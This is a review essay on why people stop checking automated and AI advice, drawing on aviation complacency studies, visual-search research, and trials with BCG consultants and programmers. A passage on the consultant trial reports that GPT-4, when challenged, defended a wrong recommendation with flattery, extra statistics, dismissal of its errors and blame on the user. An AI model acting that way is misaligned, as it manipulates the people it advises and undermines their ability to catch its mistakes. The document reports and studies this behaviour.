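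As in most such experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's help. The order made a difference in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), where people who saw the AI's advice first were quicker and accepted more of its mistakes than people who saw it after answering. Without time pressure, overall accuracy was similar either way.

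In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) randomly varied the quality of an AI's suggestions in a data-labelling task. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, while those who favoured automation relied too much on the AI's suggestions. Scepticism was not randomly assigned, so the sceptics may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they usually work.

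Experiments that swap one AI for another may change more than accuracy. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, asked volunteers on a citizen-science website to judge whether blood vessels in video clips were flowing or blocked. Each volunteer worked with one of three simulated AIs, which were equally accurate but prone to different mistakes. Volunteers were better at recognising flowing vessels, so they could spot and reject false alarms about blockages, and they did well with an AI that raised too many of them. The kind of mistake the AI made mattered most for volunteers who were about as accurate as it was.

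The two imperfect AIs in the recruiter experiment may also have differed in this way. The AIs in the news experiment may have as well, since Ma and colleagues used a simple statistical model for the 65% AI and a neural network for the 90% one. An experimenter could avoid this by starting with one AI and correcting a random selection of its mistakes, which would raise its accuracy without changing the kind of mistakes that remain.

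## Laboratory experiments on why people stop checking

Recruiters spent less time on their task when they had a better AI, and fact-checkers spent less time when their AI was confident, but neither experiment shows why. Employers need to know the reason to choose a remedy, since a bonus for catching errors may do little for a worker whose attention has drifted.

### Four explanations

The economic models described earlier assume that a person checks the AI's work only when she expects the check to be worth the effort. She may be wrong about how good the AI is, but she would check more if she had more to gain.

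A worker may instead fail to sustain her attention. People find it hard to keep watching for something that rarely happens, so even if she means to check every case, she can look at each one without taking in what she sees.

Anchoring is the tendency for a person's judgement to shift towards the first answer she sees. An anchored worker may spend as long as ever looking at a case and still end up too close to the AI's answer.

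A worker may also feel less responsible for the result. People often do less in a group than they would alone, especially when nobody can tell who contributed what. Psychologists call this social loafing, and she might do the same with an AI she sees as a colleague.

| | If the stakes rise | If checking gets cheaper | If errors become rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable saving of effort | More checking | More checking | Less checking, once people realise that errors are rarer |
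| Failure of attention | Little lasting change | Little change, unless errors also become easier to notice | A larger share of errors missed, even if people go through the same motions |
| Anchoring | Little change | Little change if the AI's answer still comes first | No change |
| Weaker responsibility | More checking if people answer for their own part of the work | Little change | Less checking, because the partner seems to need no help |

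All of these explanations except anchoring predict that people will catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. To distinguish between them, experimenters have to vary something besides the AI's accuracy, such as pay or the difficulty of checking.

### Watching a machine that usually works

Aviation researchers were studying this problem decades before language models existed. In August 1987, a Northwest Airlines jet crashed shortly after take-off from Detroit, killing all but one of the 155 people on board. The crew had not gone through the checklist that would have shown that the wings were not set for take-off, and the system that should have warned them also failed. In a NASA report, *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, Prinzel (2002) attributes the accident partly to automation complacency, the reduced monitoring of a machine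 that has usually worked well.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), appears to describe the first of the paper's two experiments, which had 24 adults.

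Participants did three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, and supervised an automated system that monitored four gauges. A gauge went out of range sixteen times every ten minutes. The automation usually corrected the fault, but when it missed one, participants had ten seconds to notice and press a key.

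In every ten-minute block, the automation caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) for some people and 9 (56.25%) for others. For the rest, it alternated between the two levels. The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes.

People with the alternating system soon learned to catch its failures, and detected more than 80% of them after the fourth block. People with constant-reliability systems did much worse. The gap was statistically significant from the second block onwards, and it narrowed but did not close when the automation shut down. Average reliability can't explain the gap, because it was about 72% both for the alternating system and for the two constant systems combined.

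When the automation's reliability was constant, its level made no detectable difference to how well people caught the faults it missed. People whose automation missed seven faults in each block did about as poorly as people whose automation missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, and it counts against the idea that people check less because a machine is more accurate. But if the groups were equal in size, each constant level had only about six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

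The researchers had predicted the effect of constant reliability from a theory by the psychologist Ellen Langer. In her account, people form an impression of a device when they first encounter it, and stop examining that impression if the device keeps behaving the same way. If its reliability changed, they would keep examining their impression.

Some of the neglect may also have been a reasonable way to save effort. People were told to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges were automated, so those who ignored the gauges were partly following instructions. However, people with constant reliability, who watched the gauges less, did no better at the two manual tasks than people with alternating reliability.

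When watching the gauges was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. This suggests that poor monitoring comes from several tasks competing for attention, rather than from an inability to sustain attention on a dull task, at least in half-hour sessions. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman repeated the comparison in 1997 with the gauges in the middle of the screen, and Prinzel reports that people whose automation had constant reliability still monitored poorly. The gauges' position at the edge of people's view therefore doesn't fully explain the missed failures.

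If operators catch the same share of failures at both reliability levels, as they seem to have done, the more reliable machine always gives the better joint result. An operator whose automation catches 56.25% of faults has to catch 71% of the rest just to match the 87.5% system running unattended. Person and machine together performed better when reliability alternated, but few employers would want to vary their equipment's reliability on purpose.

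### First failures and rare targets

People who have never seen their AI fail may be slow to notice when it does. In a two-hour simulation of air traffic control, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) gave people an automated aid that failed once early in the session and once late. According to Prinzel, people responded slowly to the first failure and faster to the second, even though they had been working much longer by then. If fading attention were the main problem, they should have responded more slowly the second time.

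A single failure can apparently make people more vigilant, much as people in the reasoning experiment by Jones and colleagues relied less on an assistant after seeing its mistakes. This effect may not last, since Prinzel cites research showing that trust falls after a malfunction and then recovers if no others follow. First failures are also hard to study because each participant experiences only one, so researchers need many participants to measure the effect precisely.

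Research on visual search is relevant to errors that are rare but still occur. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Participants had no AI or colleague to rely on, so rarity alone can make people miss more.

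In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues traced most of these misses to people wanting more evidence before they reported a target. Their ability to tell targets from clutter hardly changed. The recruiter in the earlier invented example, whose catch rate halved while her d′ stayed the same, behaved this way. Wanting more evidence may be sensible when targets are rare, since most suspicious shapes are then harmless.

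The higher miss rate for rare targets also meant fewer misses overall. Missing 7% of targets that appear in half of the images means a miss in 3.5% of all images, while missing 30% of targets that appear in 1% of images means a miss in 0.3%.

### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

Cymek and colleagues (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether people loaf when their partner is a robot. They asked 42 students to look for defects such as scratches and cracked components in 320 images of circuit boards. Half the students worked alone. The others believed a robot arm had already inspected each board, and saw red marks around the defects it had supposedly found. In fact, the robot inspected nothing, and the researchers had prepared the marks.

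The marks were perfect for the first 240 images but omitted five defects in the last 80. Students working alone found 4.23 of those five on average, and students working after the robot found 3.30.

The images were blurred except in a small square that students moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board the students uncovered and how long they took. Both groups uncovered about 90% of each board and sped up from about 19 seconds per image at the start to about 11 at the end. Neither measure differed detectably between the groups, but the tests covered only the first three quarters of the experiment, before the robot missed anything.

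Cymek and colleagues suggest that students working with the robot kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it uncovered. They point to an earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which people opened the information that would have revealed an automated system's error but missed the error, and afterwards didn't know what the information had been. If this is common, researchers can't rely on time and clicks to detect a loss of effort. It might also explain why Dell'Acqua's recruiters still opened about eight parts of each résumé when they had a nearly perfect AI.

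The evidence that the robot made students miss more is fairly weak. The published p-value is 0.029, but it appears to come from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The published test statistic implies a p-value of about 0.07 on the usual two-sided test.

It is also unclear whether students with the robot missed more defects because they felt less responsible. Students in both groups said that they felt responsible for the task and had tried hard, and the study detected no difference between the groups. A simpler explanation is that students with the robot rarely had a defect to find. About a quarter of the images contained a defect, and students working alone had to find all of these themselves. Students with the robot saw no unmarked defects in the first 240 images and five in the last 80. Given the visual-search results, we would expect more misses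 in the robot group even if nobody had thought of the robot as a teammate.

People can also put in less effort when their very accurate partner is a human rather than an AI. Cymek and Manzey (2022) had people check the quality of chemical products that someone else had already checked. When the first person made almost no mistakes, the second checked less often as time went on and missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone. The second checker may have felt less responsible or realized that there was little left to find.

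To isolate the effect of responsibility, an experiment would have to keep the partner's accuracy the same and change only who answers for a missed defect. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) came closer to this. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), they found that people who were accountable for their accuracy relied less on automated aids and made fewer mistakes from following bad recommendations. But people who have to explain their errors also have more to lose from making them, so we would expect the same result if people were only weighing the effort of checking against the consequences of a mistake.

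### Making checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, directly varied how much effort it took to check the AI's answers. They asked people which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. People working alone did about as well, with 83.5% accuracy in pilot tests.

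Some participants saw only the exit the AI suggested, while others also saw the suggested route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake without solving the maze. The mazes came in three sizes, from 10 by 10 squares to 50 by 50.

Vasconcelos and colleagues reasoned that a highlighted route saves little work in a small maze, which people can solve at a glance, but a lot in a large one. Their first study, with 340 participants, partly supported this. Without the highlighted route, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the route made no detectable difference in small mazes, but it led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions in the largest. The researchers had also predicted a reduction in medium mazes but did not find one.

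Two further studies varied how easy the explanation was to use. A written list of directions ("left, up, right") takes more work to follow than a coloured line through the maze. In one version, the line turned blue after it had crossed a wall. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the explanation took less effort to check. In another study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes, as we would expect if people value explanations for the work they save.

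This is some of the best evidence that people stop checking as a reasonable way to save effort, since the researchers varied how much effort checking took and people responded in the predicted direction. It also helps explain why other researchers have often found that explanations don't reduce over-reliance. If reading the AI's explanation takes as long as doing the task, a busy person has no reason to read it.

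The maze results have other possible explanations. A line that changes colour where the AI goes wrong makes errors more noticeable and also reduces the effort needed to find them, so it would also help someone whose attention had lapsed. People who accepted a wrong exit from a maze of 2,500 squares may have tried to check it and got lost, which Vasconcelos and colleagues would still count as over-reliance.

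### Raising the stakes

Varying pay is another way to test whether people are saving effort, but many experiments on AI advice give participants little reason to make an effort. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with AI, and roughly four in ten of those studies described a flat payment with no bonus. Participants paid this way lose no money by accepting everything the AI suggests, so if they do, experimenters learn little about how they would behave in a job where mistakes have consequences for them.

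Vasconcelos and colleagues paid a flat $4 in their first study but varied the reward for correct answers in a later one with 114 people. Participants who could earn more accepted fewer wrong suggestions. We wouldn't expect this if people accepted wrong suggestions because of anchoring or inattention, unless money also makes them concentrate harder.

Marcoccia and colleagues found a more limited effect. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some had access to advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose the model and the questions so that the advice would nearly always be wrong. Several stronger models often answered all but the hardest question correctly.

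No money was at stake in the first two experiments. People without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions in the first and 44% in the second, while those who could ask the AI declined 6% and 3%.

The other three experiments added stakes for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In Experiment 3, the researchers also reminded people of the stakes at every question. In Experiment 4, they kept the reminders and displayed the AI's answer automatically instead of on request.

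| Experiment | Stakes | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | 10 cents | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | None | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 10 cents | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | None | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | 10 cents | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People were somewhat warier of the AI when they had money at stake. Out of six questions, they asked for its advice on an average of 4.93 instead of 5.44 in Experiment 2, and 4.53 instead of 5.27 in Experiment 3. Stakes also increased the number of correct answers when AI was available. In Experiments 3 and 4, stakes had no such effect on people without AI, so the extra correct answers probably came from rejecting bad advice.

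But the AI reduced people's willingness to decline to answer by about as much with stakes as without. In Experiment 3, for example, it lowered the share of questions they declined by 30 percentage points without stakes and 33 with them. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of stakes on declining, but none of the three experiments supported this.

With these stakes, answering makes money on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In Experiment 3, people with AI got 16% of the questions right and 76% wrong, and lost an average of 36 cents over six questions, while people without AI lost about 3 cents. The difference is nearly as large as the 30 pence participants received for taking part.

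Even people who were saving effort sensibly might not have reacted strongly to such losses, because they didn't know how bad the advice was. In Experiment 2, people with both AI and stakes rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 37.7 for those with stakes and no AI. Someone who really has a 73.5% chance of being right should answer. Participants' experience with better chatbots may have given them good reason to trust this one, and a larger reward would have corrected that belief only if it led them to test the advice.

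Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether anyone looked up an answer elsewhere, so we don't know whether people tested the advice. Their experiments show that people gave up their own judgement, which is related to reducing effort but not the same. They also didn't vary the AI's accuracy, and they note that nobody has tested whether people become equally unwilling to say "I don't know" when the AI is usually right.

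### Does the AI's answer act as an anchor?

Without stakes, people with AI in these experiments got 9.2% of questions right on average, against 27.5% for people without AI. Some of them must therefore have given up correct answers they would otherwise have reached, not just replaced "I don't know" with wrong answers. Anchoring would produce this result, but we would also expect it from people who trusted the AI more than their own memory of a film.

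Experiments that vary when people see the AI's advice have the same ambiguity. In the time-pressure experiment, people accepted more of the AI's mistakes when they saw its advice first. The advice may have anchored them, or they may have accepted it because doing so could still save them most of the work.

Other researchers have tried to make people think before they accept an AI's answer, for example by making them wait for its explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe one such experiment, in which people accepted fewer wrong recommendations but also fewer correct ones. Participants performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least. The delay may have made people anchor less on the AI's answer, or it may have meant that they could no longer save time by agreeing at once.

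A cleaner test of anchoring would show people an answer they knew a computer had picked at random. Someone who was only saving effort would ignore it, since it contains no information, while an anchored person's own answer would still move towards it. None of the experiments above did this, so they provide little evidence of anchoring as distinct from saving effort.

### Weighing the explanations

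The best supported of the four explanations is that people stop checking because it is reasonable to save the effort. Only this explanation predicted how people responded both when checking became easier and when pay rose, and experimenters produced those responses by changing one thing at a time. But it can't account for the film questions, where people kept answering at a loss, unless they also held mistaken beliefs. It also fits poorly with the flight simulation, where people responded to whether reliability changed but not, as far as the small groups could show, to how high it was.

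Failures of attention also occur, though they are harder to see. They best explain why people open the right information and still miss the error. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of this research, gives attention the central role. It concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that practice alone doesn't cure it. Similarly, it concludes that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, in which people act on a machine's bad advice or overlook problems it hasn't flagged. Instructions should have worked better if people only lacked accurate information about the machine.

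The two explanations are difficult to separate because attention is a kind of effort. A person may let her mind wander because she has learned that nothing usually happens, and a bonus may restore her attention. The effect of feeling less responsible is even harder to isolate, because a partner who makes people feel less responsible usually also leaves them fewer errors to find.

An experiment could help distinguish people who are saving effort from those whose attention has failed by varying both the AI's accuracy and the reward for catching errors, then asking people what they saw on the cases they got wrong. People who were saving effort would not have opened the relevant information, but would open it for a larger reward. If attention had failed, they would have opened the information but be unable to remember it. Planted errors would supply enough mistakes to compare, but they would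 also make errors less rare, and that rarity is the condition under study.

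## Trials with consultants and programmers

Consultants and programmers write memos and code, which is longer and more open-ended work than judging a statement or finding the way out of a maze. A language model can produce full drafts of both. Most trials with these workers compare people with and without AI, so they can show that AI reduces effort, but not that its accuracy is the reason.

### The Boston Consulting Group experiment

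*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known of these trials. In 2023, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a large management consulting firm, took part, about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level. The AI was the version of GPT-4 available at the end of April 2023. No stronger model was available then, but current models are far stronger.

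The "jagged frontier" of the title is the uneven boundary between tasks an AI does well and tasks it does badly. Two tasks that look equally hard to a consultant may fall on opposite sides of it. To study both sides, the researchers gave about half of the consultants a task that GPT-4 handled well and the rest a task that it handled badly.

The researchers first had every consultant do a similar task without AI to measure initial ability. They then randomly assigned each consultant to do the main task with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after training. The training consisted of videos and documents on writing effective prompts.

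The 385 consultants assigned the task that was easier for GPT-4 had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch. The task had 18 parts, such as proposing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. It had no single right answer against which the business students who graded the responses could check them. Shoe design specialists later regraded the responses and found slightly larger gains from AI.

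The other 373 consultants advised the head of a fictional clothing company on which of its three brands to invest in. They had a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews pointed to a different brand. The designers had tested and revised the case until GPT-4 got it wrong when given only the instructions and the material.

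| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe task: quality of answers, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe task: parts completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe task: minutes to reach the last part | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand task: right brand | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand task: minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand task: coherence of the memo, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

GPT-4 improved nearly every aspect of the consultants' work on the shoe task. Those who had done worse on the first task gained the most, but the stronger consultants also gained.

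On the brand task in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, consultants with GPT-4 finished sooner but chose the wrong brand 35% of the time, compared with 16% for those without it. They were about 19 percentage points less likely to choose the right brand, which the abstract understates as "19% less likely".

This is a large loss, but the researchers set out to find a task that would produce one. The result came from a single business case, so an employer can't use it to estimate how often AI makes consultants' advice worse. That depends on how much of their work resembles the brand task, and the experiment wasn't designed to measure this.

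Most consultants with GPT-4 got the brand right. If GPT-4 recommended the wrong brand to all of them, about 65% of them caught the error.

### Did the consultants work less?

On the brand task, consultants with GPT-4 took 18% less time than those with no AI, and those who had also received training took 30% less. They may have saved this time by having GPT-4 draft the memo of 500 to 750 words that the task required, rather than by checking less. Typing 600 words at 40 words a minute takes 15 minutes, and consultants with GPT-4 saved between 7 and 11 minutes, so they could have studied the data as long as those without it and still finished early.

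Comparing the two tasks is more informative. Consultants saved 23% to 28% of their time on the task that GPT-4 did well and 18% to 30% on the brand task, which it did badly. If they had recognised that GPT-4 was weaker on the brand task, they would probably have redone the analysis themselves and saved less time. The comparison is rough because different people did two very different jobs, but it suggests that most of them didn't notice the weakness. Dell'Acqua and colleagues similarly say that the frontier isn't obvious even to professionals doing familiar work.

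The research team also measured how much of GPT-4's text the consultants kept, though only on the shoe task. For each answer, they found the most similar reply that GPT-4 had given that consultant and counted the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other:

share kept = 1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer text)

A score of 1 means the consultant submitted a reply unchanged. The most common average score was about 0.87, which a consultant could get by pasting in a reply and changing a few words. Trained consultants kept even more of the reply.

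Mollick, one of the researchers, writes that most participants simply pasted in the questions they were asked. But the score would be the same for someone who pasted in a question and copied the first reply and someone who spent twenty minutes improving the reply through further prompts before copying it. Consultants who kept more of the text on this task tended to get better grades, so leaving GPT-4's work alone may have been sensible. The trial has no matching figures for the brand task, where leaving it alone would have been a mistake.

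### The effect of training

On the brand task, consultants who had GPT-4 and training chose the right brand 60% of the time, compared with 71% for those who had GPT-4 without training. This difference could be due to chance (p between 0.08 and 0.10). The trained group also finished nearly five minutes sooner, and that difference is more reliable (p = 0.02).

On the shoe task, the trained consultants wrote slightly better answers than the untrained ones (p = 0.01). The simplest explanation for both results is that the training led consultants to let GPT-4 do more of the work, which helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. The training may also have raised their trust in it. Either way, teaching staff to write prompts doesn't necessarily teach them to check the replies.

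### Over-reliance, low stakes or persuasion

Dell'Acqua and colleagues attribute the errors to over-reliance and compare them to the recruiters' "falling asleep at the wheel". Part of this is well supported. Without help, 84% of similar consultants found the right brand, so most of those who went wrong with GPT-4 had the ability and the information to find it.

It is less clear that they trusted GPT-4 too much. Lijo points out that someone who knew exactly how often it was wrong would also check little if mistakes had few consequences, and that the published data can't distinguish this from misplaced trust.

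The consultants did have an incentive, because anyone who made an honest effort earned recognition that counted towards the annual bonus. The worst 5% lost it, while the top 20% were praised to their supervisors. But 28% of the consultants doing the brand task chose the wrong brand, with or without AI, so most of them must have kept the recognition. The researchers judged a memo's coherence separately from its conclusion, and a fluent memo recommending the wrong brand could still look like good work.

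Another of Lijo's ideas helps to show how low the stakes would have to be. He divides the time that a tool saves by the extra errors it causes, which gives the cost per error at which the tool stops being worthwhile:

break-even cost of an error = average minutes saved per task / increase in the error rate

Consultants with GPT-4 saved about 9.2 minutes on average, but their error rate rose by about 19 percentage points. If we ignore the better writing, using GPT-4 on this task was worthwhile only if a wrong recommendation would take less than about 48 minutes to put right (9.2 divided by 0.19). It would take far longer for a company deciding where to invest, though it might well take less for a consultant in an experiment about an invented company.

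The consultants without AI had the same incentives and still spent 38 minutes on the case, so low stakes alone can't explain the errors. The errors must have happened because GPT-4 offered a shortcut and the stakes were too low to stop people from taking it. To separate this explanation from misplaced trust, Lijo suggests varying the stakes or telling some participants how often the AI gets this kind of task wrong.

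It is also possible that the consultants did check, but GPT-4's replies persuaded them to drop their doubts. Joint accuracy would then fall with little or no fall in effort. The evidence comes from a later analysis of the chat logs by Steven Randazzo and colleagues, which Walsh describes in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*. They studied 72 BCG consultants who had questioned GPT-4's output while working on the brand case.

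When these consultants asked for a justification, GPT-4 usually produced more statistics to support its original recommendation. If they pressed further, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort but kept the same recommendation. Further challenges produced more varied arguments. Some replies admitted a small error but called it unimportant, and others blamed the consultant for leaving out data.

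This would be a hard problem for an employer to solve, because asking people to question the AI more would only expose them to more of its arguments. It still fits Dell'Acqua's model of the recruiter, because the model assumes that a check always reveals the truth, whereas a consultant who asks GPT-4 to check its own work is relying on the system that made the mistake. That takes real effort but achieves little, and someone who goes back to the interview notes has a much better chance of finding the error.

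Still, the analysis can't show how many people changed their minds because of GPT-4's arguments. Randazzo and colleagues had no comparison group whose AI expressed uncertainty instead of arguing, and consultants who questioned the output may have differed from those who didn't. Consultants with GPT-4 also finished early on average, so long disputes with it probably weren't typical. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that the findings compromise the whole idea of keeping a human in the loop. One business case and a 2023 model are too little evidence for that, particularly since most people in the trial who used the model still reached the right answer.

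GPT-4 also made wrong answers more convincing. Graders who hadn't been told which brand was right gave wrong memos written without AI an average of 5.3 out of 10 for coherence. After adjusting for the consultants' backgrounds and earlier performance, Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 raised a wrong memo's score by 1.4 to 1.8 points, to about 7. Correct memos written without AI averaged 6.0. The estimate is imprecise because only about 20 consultants without AI chose the wrong brand, but a manager who judges a memo by how well it reads would probably miss the error.

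### Consultants who handed over the whole task

Randazzo and colleagues also used the logs to study how the 244 consultants who had GPT-4 for the brand task worked with it. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, who were part of the team, divide these consultants into three groups in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (2026).

About 60% of the consultants with GPT-4 were "cyborgs", who used it at every stage, breaking the problem into steps and challenging its output. Another 14% were "centaurs", who did the analysis themselves and asked for help with particular things. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one who asked how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in a spreadsheet. The remaining 27% were "self-automators", who typically copied all the data into one or two prompts and submitted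 what came back. Of these, 44% changed nothing and the rest made only superficial edits, so about one in eight of all the consultants with GPT-4 submitted its work unchanged.

This is the clearest sign of disengagement in the trial, and the rate may be higher in ordinary offices. Lifshitz points out in Walsh's *3 ways to use AI* that the participants were diligent and knew researchers were watching.

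Centaurs chose the right brand most often. Centaurs and cyborgs wrote about equally persuasive memos, and self-automators wrote less persuasive ones. Self-automators may explain part of the fall in accuracy, but they can't account for every wrong answer. About 85 of the 244 consultants with GPT-4 chose the wrong brand, and only about 66 of the 244 were self-automators. Even if every self-automator was wrong, about 19 wrong answers came from people who had worked on the problem with GPT-4 or used it selectively. Candelon and colleagues report that some cyborgs asked GPT-4 to check its work and then accepted a confident defence of a wrong answer.

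However, 244 consultants without AI would have made about 38 errors, so GPT-4 added about 47, and the self-automators could in principle account for all of those. The count therefore shows that some consultants went wrong without handing over the task, but handing it over may still have been the main reason accuracy fell.

We also can't conclude that a self-automator would have done better by working like a centaur, because the consultants chose their own way of working. Those who chose to do the analysis themselves may have been better analysts or more interested in the case. The logs also contain only what people typed to GPT-4, so we can't tell whether a consultant who submitted a reply unchanged had first spent time comparing it with the interview notes. Candelon and colleagues warn employers about the opposite mistake of counting only the final edits, which makes someone who revises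 a draft through many prompts and then accepts it look just like a self-automator.

They also argue that self-automators learned nothing, while cyborgs became better at using AI and centaurs learned more about business. This is plausible, but the only evidence is how people worked and what they said in interviews. The researchers would have had to test the consultants afterwards to measure what they had learned, as one of the trials with programmers did.

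### Programmers and insecure code

Many trials with programmers measure only speed. Lijo cites one by Peng and colleagues (2023), in which people using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished a small task in 56% less time than people without it. The result doesn't show whether the Copilot users read the code they accepted.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues asked 47 people, mostly students, to write code in which a mistake could create a security hole, such as a function that encrypts a message. Some had an assistant based on codex-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. Those participants wrote less secure code than the others but were more likely to believe that their code was secure.

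We would expect people who have stopped checking to be falsely confident, but Perry and colleagues didn't measure how carefully participants checked. A student who doesn't know what secure encryption looks like can read every line of the assistant's code and still miss the problem. Among participants with the assistant, those who trusted it less and put more work into their prompts wrote code with fewer security holes. This suggests that effort mattered, though the more careful participants may also have known more about security.

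The model was also much weaker than today's. A modern assistant would make fewer of these mistakes, so programmers might write safer code with it even if they checked less. To find out whether they do check less, researchers would have to give similar people either a weak or a strong assistant and record what they read.

### Understanding a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) measured something closer to mental effort. Fifty-two programmers completed tasks using Trio, a Python library that was new to them and that lets a program do several things at once. About half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

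Those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, and those who had worked without it scored 67%. The assistant saved them little time, and the difference in time was not statistically significant. The group with the assistant understood much less of what it was doing, even though it worked for about as long. Time is therefore a poor measure of effort here, as it was for the students who inspected circuit boards after a robot.

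How people used the assistant was also related to how much they learned. Some delegated all of the coding and finished quickly but understood little of the library. Others asked the assistant for explanations or asked how the library worked, and they did much better on the quiz. Like the BCG consultants, participants chose their own approach, so this comparison isn't randomized.

The assistant could write correct code for these tasks, so people who relied on it took little risk at the time. The trial supports the idea that AI reduces effort, but it can't show that less effort led to worse code. The danger comes later, because programmers who don't understand a library will find it harder to spot mistakes in code that uses it. The gap between the groups was largest on questions about debugging. In terms of Lijo's model, these programmers will take longer to find an error when there is one,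 so they may check less even if the AI is no more accurate than before.

### Experienced programmers on their own projects

In METR's trial, AI tools slowed down 16 experienced open-source developers, who believed the tools had made them faster. The developers worked on software they had helped maintain for years, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models in early 2025.

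The size of the slowdown depends on the calculation. Lijo reanalysed the public data on the 246 tasks and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on the type of average used. The figure is 34% without a correction for a chance imbalance between the tasks done with and without AI. Each task was done only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody knows how long it would have taken under the other condition. Lijo calculates that AI could have sped up anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

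METR's recordings and logs are better evidence about effort than the total time is. The developers accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, so they had not stopped checking. They knew the code well enough to spot poor suggestions, and they had reason to reject them because they cared about the code's quality and would have to live with any mistakes. The BCG consultants probably had less reason to check, since they were advising a fictional company.

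Experienced developers may still check less as the tools improve. They rejected most of what the AI offered because much of it wasn't good enough, and the economic models predict that they would read less closely if it were. When METR repeated the trial later in 2025 with newer tools, the raw results suggested that AI had begun to speed developers up. But many developers had kept tasks out of the trial that they didn't want to do without AI, which made the estimate unreliable. Programmers now also supervise agents that write code with little help, and researchers have studied this work mainly through usage records.

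### Stronger and weaker coding assistants

Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, compared assistants of different strength. They had 243 programmers solve coding problems, and most of the programmers had help from one of seven language models from 2023 and 2024. Programmers generally got more done with the models that scored better on standard coding tests, although the gain was smaller than one would expect from the difference in scores. Those who preferred a model's suggestions didn't necessarily perform better with it.

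A better assistant therefore raised joint performance in this trial, which counts against the joint-accuracy claim for this kind of work. But the programmers could run their code against a set of tests and see within seconds whether it failed, so they had little need to read suggestions closely. Software at work often has errors that no test covers, and a programmer who trusts a strong assistant still has to find those by reading. The trial measured how quickly people finished and how many suggestions they accepted, both of which would change with a better assistant even if people read its code as carefully as before.

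## Experiments with analysts, radiologists and other expert evaluators

If credit analysts or radiologists stop checking a good AI, their mistakes could go unnoticed for much longer than a programmer's. A programmer can run a test and learn within seconds whether the code fails, but a credit analyst may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and a radiologist may never learn whether a diagnosis was right.

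The experiments below compare AI with no AI, or vary how the same AI presents its advice. None of them varies the AI's accuracy, so any claim that analysts work less because their AI is accurate has weaker support than the same claim about recruiters.

### Choosing not to look

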